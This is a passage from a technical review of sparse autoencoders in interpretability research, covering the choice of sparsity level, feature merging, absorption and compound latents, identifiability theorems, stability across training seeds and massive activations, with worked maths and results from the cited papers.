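For the same 50 concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a hand-built correct SAE, limited to an L0 of 5, with an SAE trained at that L0. On 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. With about eleven concepts present and only five latents active, the correct SAE leaves out roughly six concepts, while the trained SAE's merged latents recover a little of each.

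This is a problem for a standard way of comparing SAE designs. Researchers train each design at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0 (a sparsity-reconstruction plot), and prefer the design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, the plot would rank a perfect dictionary below a merged one, so a researcher whose training method found exactly the right concepts might discard that method. The problem is worse with real models, because nobody knows which part of the plot is below the true L0.

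The mismatch between reconstruction and concept recovery also appears at a larger scale. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 concepts, so the dictionaries were too narrow to give each concept its own latent. The true L0 was 34, and the SAEs' L0 ranged from 15 to 45. Of the five designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs, which also require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone, matched the true concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one after another, reduced their reconstruction error by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, without learning the concepts. None of the five designs recovered the concepts perfectly, even though the data was built to follow the linear representation hypothesis.

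### Choosing L0 without knowing the concepts

An earlier version of *Sparse but Wrong* used a decoder-projection score, $s_n^{\mathrm{dec}}$, rather than reconstruction to identify the right L0. The score is the $n$th largest projection of the activations onto the latents' decoder directions, including those of inactive latents. Here $n$ is far larger than the number of latents that should be active; about half the dictionary's width worked best.

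Most latents should be unrelated to any given input. If each latent represents one concept, the input's projections onto those unrelated latents should be close to zero, and so should the $n$th largest projection. Merged latents contain parts of many concepts, so an input projects noticeably onto latents that shouldn't respond to it, and the score rises. Researchers choose an L0 by training SAEs at several L0s and picking the one with the lowest score. If the curve has no clear minimum, they pick the L0 at the bend just before the score climbs steeply at low L0.

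The 2026 version relies instead on a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

In this formula, $n$ is the dictionary's width. If two latents for orthogonal concepts have absorbed components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same third concept, their cosine changes from 0 to $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. In the 50-concept experiment, where all the concepts had orthogonal directions, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks can learn to place related concepts close together, as with the months in a circle. A correct dictionary of such a network would have latents with sizeable cosines, so the lowest average need not indicate the best dictionary.

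Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on real models and compared their projection scores with results from sparse probing, in which a simple classifier has to detect a labelled concept using only a few latents, here usually 16. Over more than 100 probing tasks, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, where the projection score bends, for both layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b they put the right value at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Those SAEs come from various models and layers, so the figure of 200 doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that many are too sparse.

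The agreement with probing is useful because the probing tasks have human labels and do not depend on the decoder's geometry, but the agreement is looser than in the toy models. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for Gemma's layer 5 was almost flat over a long stretch above the bend, and its minimum lay within that stretch. The cosine measure was lowest at a slightly smaller L0 than the projection score. In layer 12, the cosine measure agreed better with single-latent probing, while the projection score agreed better with 16-latent probing.

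Even one dictionary may have no single best L0. In Gemma's layer 12, more of the projections were close to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but those in a separate group had become very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was still too low for some latents and already too high for others.

### Whether there is a correct dictionary

The toy experiments all judge a latent against a known list of concepts, which a real model may not have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some captured information the smaller SAEs had missed. They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs, and found that latents in large dictionaries often break down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and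 the latents in large ones are not basic units either. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, or looking for basic units another way.

Multidimensional concepts also complicate the choice of L0. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as allocating latents among concepts, where a concept may occupy a whole subspace. One dictionary might cover the circle of months with four latents and another with forty, and the number active on the word "March" could differ between them. The right L0 would then depend on the dictionary's width as well as on the model. Width matters even for simple concepts, because a dictionary that covers only some of them should have fewer latents active at once. Circles could also explain a positive hedging degree, since a new latent placed on the circle could push its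 neighbours along, moving old latents in the new direction even if they had never contained a separate concept.

That paper's analysis can't settle whether this happens, since it assumes that each latent serves only one concept, which excludes hedging from the start.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that there is a definite set of concepts to recover. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ concepts from a large stock, that the concepts have suitable directions, and that they occur in enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. For example, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". One word then describes the usual scene, but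 describing a tree standing alone takes a second word for the missing sidewalk. The argument depends on the concepts sometimes occurring apart, and Peng and colleagues accept that no method could separate two concepts that always occur together.

They also prove that a dictionary with too few latents should recover the most common concepts, provided its sparsity is right. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in larger ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas principal components from different collections usually shared none and never more than 15%. Such overlap would be surprising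 if dictionaries divided up the activations arbitrarily.

Much of the apparent conflict between this and the work on hedging, which says that narrow dictionaries corrupt their latents, comes from how close a match each side requires. In the theory, a latent recovers a concept if the cosine between their directions exceeds a threshold. The animal latent from the eigenvector example has a cosine of 0.96 with its concept, so it would pass a threshold of 0.9 despite its dog component of 0.29. It could also reappear in wider dictionaries, or in ones trained on other texts, as long as dogs remained common among the animals and had no latent of their own. The theory's guarantee also depends on sparsity, so if most public dictionaries do have too low an L0, it does not cover them. Stability across dictionaries is thus fair evidence that a latent's main concept is real, but it doesn't rule out a smaller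 component of another concept, which would still affect a monitor's readings and the results of steering.

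## Absorbed and compound latents

Even a dictionary with room for every concept can contain latents that don't match single concepts. In feature absorption, a latent that appears to track a general concept fails to fire on some examples of it, because a more specific latent also represents the general concept in those cases. A compound latent represents a combination such as "blue square" and fires in place of separate latents for "blue" and "square". Unlike hedging, which lowers the reconstruction error, these two errors lower the sparsity penalty, so they can appear even when the reconstruction is perfect.

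### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Take again the directions $f_1$ for "animal" and $f_2$ for "dog", with $f_1 + f_2$ as the activation vector for a dog. This time the dictionary has two latents, so it could give each concept its own and fire both on a dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, compare that solution with a family of others, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

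$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and there are no biases. On a cat, only the first latent fires, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. On a dog, the two activations are $1-\delta$ and $1$, which gives

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the total activation on a dog is $2-\delta$, so a penalty on activations favours more absorption. At $\delta = 1$, the first latent's encoder detects "animal but not dog", and the second latent's decoder writes "dog plus animal". A dog then activates one latent instead of two. The proof does not account for the lengths of the decoder directions, but the length-weighted penalty that Templeton and colleagues used also favours absorption. For a dog, that penalty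 is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

SAEs do learn this solution in training. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial concepts, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When one concept appeared only together with another, the SAE learned absorbed latents for that pair and still recovered the other two concepts. A BatchTopK SAE also learned absorbed latents, even without a sparsity penalty, because using fewer active latents for one concept leaves more to reduce the error on another.

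Absorption is often partial because concepts vary in strength. If "animal" has strength $a$ and "dog" has strength $b$, the reconstruction is exact only while $a \geq \delta b$. When $a$ is smaller, the dog latent adds too much "animal" and no latent can subtract the excess. In one run, the general concept's strength varied around 1. When the specific concept was also present, the general latent fired at 0.22 for a general concept strength of 1, at 0.12 for 0.9, and not at all for 0.75. These values fit a $\delta$ of about 0.78.

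### First letters in Gemma-2-2b

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, using the first letter of a word as the concept because its labels are indisputable. They prompted Gemma-2-2b to name the first letter of a token and recorded the activations at that token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

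No dictionary matched the probes on average F1, a score that combines precision (the share of tokens a latent fires on that have the right letter) with recall (the share of tokens with that letter that it fires on). Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision but low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

One latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. With the probe's direction removed from this latent, ablating it no longer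 had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the word latent had absorbed the letter concept and that the model was using the absorbed part.

Their absorption rate counts such cases as a share of the tokens the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if the letter's main latents are all inactive and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest ablation effect. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It is probably an underestimate, since it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses a graded measure of how much of the probe's direction comes from other latents when the main ones supply too little.

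A latent can also miss cases for other reasons. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the plain miss rate, but 0.95 with the rate of misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired instead. Each absorbing latent took over only about 1% of the tokens that the main latent missed, so a general latent's gaps can be spread over many specific latents.

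### Whether greater width helps

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's width or sparsity would not be enough to remove absorption. Peng and colleagues have since found a case in which a general latent is lost and then returns as the dictionary grows. In their SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model, a latent for the prefix "a" had a recall of at least 0.88 on "ab", "ap" and "as" with 512 latents. With 2,048 latents, its recall on these prefixes fell to between 0.24 and 0.39 because latents for the longer prefixes fired instead. With 131,072 latents, recall was 0.93 or higher.

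That comparison varies sparsity as well as SAE size. The two smaller SAEs could use 32 latents on each text, and the largest could use 128. When the researchers allowed the smaller ones as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, which suggests that its main cause was excessive sparsity. Their proof that large dictionaries recover general and specific concepts together also assumes that the specific concept can be stronger than the general one. This is the condition under which full absorption damages the reconstruction, and how often it holds in language models is an open question.

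Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect, in which one shared parent direction replaces several child latents. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each made of the parent direction plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

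$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The parent latent is never the better option when only one child is active, which fits the first-letter results, since each token is only one word. It can be the better option when several children are active. TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings.

Absorption also can't explain every latent that stops firing when a description becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and found that adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed a similar trend.

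### Compound latents

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, at least most of the time, while compounding requires only that two concepts sometimes appear together. Leask and colleagues illustrate compounding with three colours and three shapes. Six basic latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active for each. Nine compound latents, including one for "blue square", can do the same with only one active for each, so a sparsity penalty favours them if the dictionary is wide enough.

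In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller version with two sets of two concepts. Every input contained one concept from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. A toy network stored the four concepts in two dimensions, with the two members of each set pointing in opposite directions, and the SAEs trained on those two dimensions. The compound solution needed no extra width because there were as many combinations as basic concepts.

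When the two concepts in an input always had equal strengths, only one of five SAEs found any basic concepts. This is not very surprising, since the network saw only balanced pairs. But the SAEs almost always learned the combinations even when the strengths were independent. A few found basic concepts at some settings, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with compound latents.

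A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the strengths $a$ and $b$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact. Basic latents then have a total activation of $a + b$, which averages 1. Compound latents lie on the diagonals, so a second latent must account for any difference between $a$ and $b$. Their total activation is $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$, which averages 0.94. On an input with only one concept, the compound latents' total activation is 1.41 times that of the basic ones. Basic latents therefore have the lower average once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single concept. When Anders and colleagues tried 75%, more of the SAEs found basic concepts, but not reliably, so training may sometimes settle on compound latents even when basic ones would have a lower total activation.

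They expect the problem to fade with larger sets of concepts, because each combination then becomes much rarer than its parts. It can return when an SAE has more latents than there are concepts. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the work on absorption, gave an SAE eight latents for four independent concepts, each present on 20% of inputs. Two latents died and one duplicated another. One of the remaining latents represented two concepts together and fired alone when both were present, although they co-occurred only by chance, on 4% of inputs. An SAE with a tied encoder and decoder recovered the four concepts exactly and left the other latents unused.

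Real dictionaries contain latents that look compound. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four parts per latent. The parts of an "Einstein" latent included scientists, famous people and words starting with E. Absorption would produce the last of these. But a latent that has parts isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model may well represent Einstein as a distinct person.

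### How the errors differ

| | Cause | Effect of greater width | Encoder and decoder | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Correlated concepts and too few latents or active slots | Usually less merging | Both contain the second concept, usually with the same sign | One latent fires on two concepts, often at different strengths |
| Absorption | One concept implies another, and sparsity favours firing one latent | More absorption in Gemma Scope, but general latents can return if L0 also rises | The general encoder excludes the specific concept, and the specific decoder includes the general one | A general latent with odd gaps |
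| Compounding | Sparsity favours one latent for a combination | More room for combinations | The decoder adds the concepts, and the basic encoders exclude the combination | Both basic latents go silent when the concepts meet |
| Ordinary splitting | The dictionary has room for subtypes | More and finer subtypes | Each encoder picks out a subtype, and the decoders share a general part | Several latents cover the concept between them |

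Splitting is often harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l, and someone who wants "starts with L" can use both. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that separate latents for commas, periods and question marks may leave no latent for punctuation in general, which could be the concept the model uses.

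### A latent for political insults

If a latent fires only on insults in political text, the network may represent political insult as a single concept, or the dictionary may have combined separate concepts of hostility and politics into one latent.

The other latents in the dictionary help to identify the cause. If none of them separately represents hostility or politics, merging is likely. With a threshold of 1, the mixed latent from the forum example would fire only on the furious post about taxes, but its scores before the threshold would reveal the mixture. If a hostility latent fires on the angry note about parking but not on political insults, while a politics latent fires on political text whether or not it is hostile, the cause is absorption. If neither fires on political insults, the latent that does is compound. In ordinary splitting, sibling latents would cover insults about sport,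 parking and other topics.

These patterns do not reveal whether the network has the concept. A real concept of political insult would imply hostility, so training would have the same reason to let its latent absorb hostility. The evidence has to come from the network's activations. Let $\bar h$ be the average activation vector for each of four kinds of text, hostile and political ($HP$), only hostile ($H$), only political ($P$) and neither ($0$), and compute

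$$\Delta = \bar h_{HP} - \bar h_H - \bar h_P + \bar h_0$$

If the network simply adds hostility and politics, $\Delta$ is close to zero. If political insults are just angrier than other insults, $\Delta$ points along the hostility direction. Any part of $\Delta$ outside the plane of the hostility and politics directions is evidence of something extra. This could be a concept of political insult, or something that tends to accompany political insults, such as politicians' names. The four sets of texts therefore need to match in their use of names and other accompanying features.

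### Attribution to the wrong latent

Absorption can make a general latent look irrelevant to a behaviour that its concept causes, because an inactive latent has a gradient attribution of zero and ablating it changes nothing.

Suppose a model becomes rude in response to any kind of hostility, with each unit of hostility raising its rudeness score by 1, and 90 of 100 hostile test prompts are political. With a clean dictionary, the hostility latent has an average attribution of 1 and the political-insult latent has 0. With full absorption, the averages are 0.1 and 0.9, even though the model is the same. A developer would probably conclude that political insults are the problem and leave the model's response to other hostility unchanged. If dozens of specific latents have each absorbed a few cases, each may score too low for the developer to investigate it.

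The developer could repeat the test that Chanin and colleagues used on "short" by removing the hostility direction from the political-insult latent before ablating it. If the effect disappears, it came from hostility. The test requires an independent estimate of the hostility direction, and a probe trained on the same forum posts might also detect politics.

A monitor built on the hostility latent would miss all the political insults. Inspecting the latent's strongest examples would not reveal this gap, because every text on which it fires is hostile. Researchers could find the gaps in the first-letter latents because they knew the first letter of every token, but nobody has complete labels for deception. Without them, a low attribution score for a "deception" latent is weak evidence that deception played no part, because the latent may have failed to fire even where deception was involved.

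## When co-occurring concepts can be separated

Merging, absorption and compounding all appeared in toy models where the experimenters knew the correct dictionary and training produced a different one. A better training method might avoid these errors, but only if the activations contain enough information to determine the correct dictionary. Statisticians call a dictionary identifiable if the data and a stated set of assumptions rule out all others, except trivial variants such as the same latents in a different order.

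### Concepts that never occur apart

Suppose hostility and political argument always appear together and at the same strength $c$. The part of the activation vector that they account for is then $c(w_H + w_P)$. But for any vector $u$,

$$w_H + w_P = (w_H + u) + (w_P - u)$$

so the two directions on the right reconstruct every activation as well as the true ones do. The data determine the sum of the two directions and nothing about how to divide it. More text with the same pattern does not help. Neither do labels, because every text with the label "hostile" also has the label "political". Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, make this point about supervised and unsupervised methods alike. They add that a couple of examples in which the concepts come apart can be enough in theory. The angry note about parking would be one.

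Extra assumptions can sometimes replace the missing examples. If the two strengths vary independently and each is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the activations fill a parallelogram whose sides run along the two directions. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique for separating mixed signals, relies on independence in this way. But independence is the most doubtful assumption for concepts that co-occur. For example, the angriest posts on a forum may also be the most political.

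Even when the data do contain the answer, an SAE may not find it, as the merged latent for animals and dogs showed.

### What recovery theorems assume

SAEs provably recover the true concepts under certain conditions, several of which fail when concepts are correlated. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) proves full recovery for SAEs without biases when concepts are extremely rare and occur independently, and the directions of any two concepts are either at right angles or point partly away from each other. Under these assumptions, almost no input contains more than one concept, so the SAE rarely has to separate concepts. When an input contains a single concept, the latent for that concept fires, and every other latent has a zero or negative value before the ReLU, so it stays off.

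Cui and colleagues also give an example in which three concepts are present at once, with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third share a coordinate with opposite signs, so they partly cancel, leaving 0.2. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third concept and makes the second, which is the strongest, look weaker than the first.

Rarity prevents this only if the concepts are independent. If concepts A and B each occur on a share $p$ of inputs and have correlation $\rho$, then

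$$P(B \mid A) = p + \rho(1-p)$$

With $\rho = 0$, this probability approaches zero as the concepts become rarer. With the correlation of 0.36 from the two-topic example, it stays at or above 36% however rare they are. The condition on directions is also doubtful for correlated concepts, because Elhage and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues found that networks often represent them in similar directions.

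*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) allows several concepts to be present at a time. It gives conditions under which two SAEs trained separately on the same data must learn nearly the same directions and activations, ignoring order and sign. Both SAEs must have a low reconstruction error, and the concepts' strengths must vary enough. The other conditions concern overlap and co-occurrence.

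The overlap condition says that, for the latents active on any two inputs taken together,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions, each of length 1, and $z$ is any set of strengths for those latents. A small $\delta$ means that the directions are close to right angles. Suppose instead that two latents have a cosine of 0.8. Raising one strength and lowering the other by the same amount then has little effect on the activation vector, because $\lVert Dz\rVert^2$ is only $0.2\lVert z\rVert^2$. A reconstruction error of 0.1 could hide an error of 0.22 in the strengths. When a network places related concepts close together, even a correct dictionary has this problem.

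The co-occurrence condition excludes pairs of latents that always fire together, but it allows partial correlation. It also requires that, for every latent, some two inputs have that latent and no other in common. A correct dictionary for a hierarchy violates this requirement, because any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal". An absorbed dictionary can meet it, because a dog activates only the dog latent, although the animal and dog directions then overlap with a cosine of 0.71. The theorem guarantees that the SAEs match each other, not that they match the network, so two SAEs could agree closely because both had learned the absorbed solution.

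### Four concepts with adjustable correlation

Mueller and colleagues tested how well real methods separate concepts as the correlation between them increases. They used a probabilistic grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1 by repeating training sentences that had both.

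They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a very small open model. On the activations, they trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs, SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in space, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the labels.

Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, such as "science", they found the latent that correlated with it most strongly on the training sentences. They then measured that correlation on the test sentences, where the concepts were independent, and averaged over the concepts. If science and positive sentiment almost always occur together in training, a science latent can be selected for positive sentiment, but its correlation with positive sentiment will be low on the test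 sentences.

Scores for the probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. The probes' scores fell even though they were trained with labels, because a classifier can reduce its errors by treating science as evidence of positive sentiment when the two are correlated in its training sentences. The probes still scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. Among the unsupervised methods, SSAEs did best or nearly best, followed by Top-K SAEs, which were weaker on positive sentiment. Public SAEs trained on large collections of natural text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

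The SSAEs' score stayed level even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best architecture, a correlation may not matter unless it is nearly complete, but this is probably too optimistic. At a correlation of 1, science and positive sentiment always occur together in the training sentences, so by their own argument no method can separate the two without further assumptions. A latent that responded equally to both would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with each on the test sentences, so a level score does not prove that the SSAEs separated them. Mueller and colleagues also trained the SSAEs on the last layer of each model and the other SAEs on a middle layer, which makes the architectures harder to compare.

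A second set of scores helps to explain why even the better SAEs were far from perfect. Disentanglement measures whether a latent is useful for predicting only one concept:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, the score is 1 if all of a latent's importance belongs to one concept, 0.5 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if it is split evenly among all four. Completeness applies the same formula with the roles of latents and concepts swapped, and measures whether a concept depends on only one latent. Informativeness measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from all the latents, and explicitness measures whether a simple classifier is enough.

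Every type of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low on completeness. The concepts were easy to recover from the dictionary as a whole, but each was spread over many latents. Classifiers restricted to a few latents generally needed about ten before their performance levelled off. For these sentences, splitting one concept across several latents was therefore a bigger problem than merging several concepts into one latent.

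This is encouraging, but it covers only four simple concepts in a narrow range of sentences. The disentanglement score also ignores anything without a label. A latent that mixed science with long words would get full marks if it predicted none of the other three concepts. (The same researchers' steering tests gave less favourable results.)

### Thousands of known concepts, and Matryoshka dictionaries

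Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also computed each latent's F1 on SynthSAEBench, their artificial benchmark, by treating the latent as a detector for the concept closest to it. Matryoshka SAEs again did best, with an average F1 that peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activation threshold, and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower and performed similarly to each other. As in Gemma Scope, SAEs with a higher L0 had better recall and worse precision.

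Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison with the SAEs somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers used labels to tune each probe's threshold and the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts. It still shows that the activations contained enough information to detect these concepts almost perfectly, but the SAEs failed to extract it.

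When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations, the SAEs generally explained more variance and their F1 fell slightly, as one would expect if they were merging correlated concepts. The benchmark shrinks the shared factors whenever they would leave a concept with almost no noise of its own. By its formulas, this limits the typical correlation between two scores to roughly 0.08, even at the strongest setting, so the small drop in F1 is little evidence of how SAEs handle pairs of concepts with a correlation of 0.5. However, two thirds of the benchmark's concepts belong to hierarchies, a much stronger form of dependence, and the researchers think that hierarchy and superposition hid most of the effect of the random correlations.

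Matryoshka SAEs suit hierarchies because of how their loss works. It adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. In the benchmark, $m$ was 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. This encourages the first latents to represent common, general concepts.

In the earlier animal and dog example, 30% of inputs have an animal other than a dog and 10% have a dog. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, and the first must also work alone. If the second latent absorbed "animal" on dogs, the first would be inactive there, and its own reconstruction would have an error of 2 on every dog instead of 1. The nested loss therefore discourages absorption. But it also treats the first latent as a one-latent dictionary, where merging reduces the error.

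To see how much merging remains, let the first latent's direction be $v = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$ and the second's be at right angles to it. With no biases or sparsity penalty, the total loss is

$$\big(0.5 - v^{\top}Mv\big) + 0.3\sin^2\theta$$

with the same matrix $M$ as before. The bracket is the first latent's error when it works alone. The last term is the full dictionary's error, which comes only from animals that are not dogs. The total is smallest at

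$$v \approx 0.99\,f_1 + 0.16\,f_2$$

The dog component falls from 0.29 to 0.16 but does not disappear. With the ordinary loss and no sparsity penalty, two latents could reconstruct everything exactly without mixing. A Matryoshka dictionary reduces absorption but causes some hedging. That tradeoff seems worthwhile when most dependence is hierarchical, as in the benchmark. Hostility and politics do not imply each other, so there is less absorption to prevent, but the hedging remains.

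### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Researchers do not have a list of a real model's true concepts, but they can train the same SAE twice from different random seeds and compare the results. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of latents recurred between two runs on Llama-3-8B. They also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by the latents largely recur even when the individual latents do not.

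Latents with similar directions can still activate on different inputs. Nelson and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and paired up the latents of different runs. The paired directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but on a given input, only about 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. An SAE that allows negative activations raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%. Another variant, which computes its activations in several steps, was almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but on Pythia it was slightly less stable than the ordinary SAE, so stability on artificial data is weak evidence of stability on a language model.

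If two runs produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, the data and the training method do not determine the dictionary. A claim based on one latent from one run might not hold after retraining. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement for some uses, since two conflicting accounts of a network's mechanism cannot both be correct.

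However, a latent that does not recur may still represent something real. A narrow dictionary has to leave out many concepts, and two runs may leave out different ones. Two dictionaries could also cover the circle of months with latents at different points, so that both describe the circle well but few of their latents match.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because runs on the same correlated text can all learn the same merged latent. A merged latent can also reappear in dictionaries of different widths. Comparing runs on collections of text in which the correlation differs would be more informative. If hostility and politics are strongly correlated in one collection and independent in another, a latent whose direction changes between the two probably reflects some of that correlation.

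### Massive activations

Some disagreement between seeds is unrelated to the concepts in the text. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, especially the first. These values are often similar for every input, and they attract the model's attention to those tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component explained 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, largely because of massive activations.

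This component has a well-defined direction $v_1$, but a Top-K SAE can reconstruct it in many ways. One latent can point along it, or several can point partly along it and cancel elsewhere. For example, take two latents with directions

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v_1 - 0.87\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v_1$. If both fire at strength $c$, their sum is $c\,v_1$. Because the choice of $u$ is arbitrary, another run can use different latents and reconstruct the component equally well.

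Ablating one of these latents halves the component and also leaves the other latent's large contribution along $u$ uncancelled. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay outside $v_1$. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from ablating the whole latent. A large ablation effect can therefore be an artifact of how a particular dictionary divides up the activations.

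These latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but they often dominate rankings by ablation effect. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The two Gemma models, where the first component was least dominant, did not have this problem.

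Massive activations also distort explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan call this confounding in a broad sense, because a large nuisance component distorts the measures of both importance and fit.

Their fix is to subtract the first component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and reduced the error outside the first component by up to 34%. With an existing dictionary, excluding latents that align with the component from the ranking worked about as well for recurrence. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations also helped, because several partly aligned latents need a larger total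 activation than one aligned latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%.

These are good reasons to check for massive activations before ranking latents by importance. But removing one dominant direction fixed only the top of the ranking. Across all latents, only 44% to 68% recurred afterward, much as before. Removing that direction also doesn't separate hostility from politics, unless the first component happens to be what links them.

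### PCA whitening

Whitening changes every direction of the activation space instead of removing one. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, subtract the mean $\mu$ from the activations and write their covariance matrix as $C = E\Lambda E^{\top}$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances. The whitened activation is

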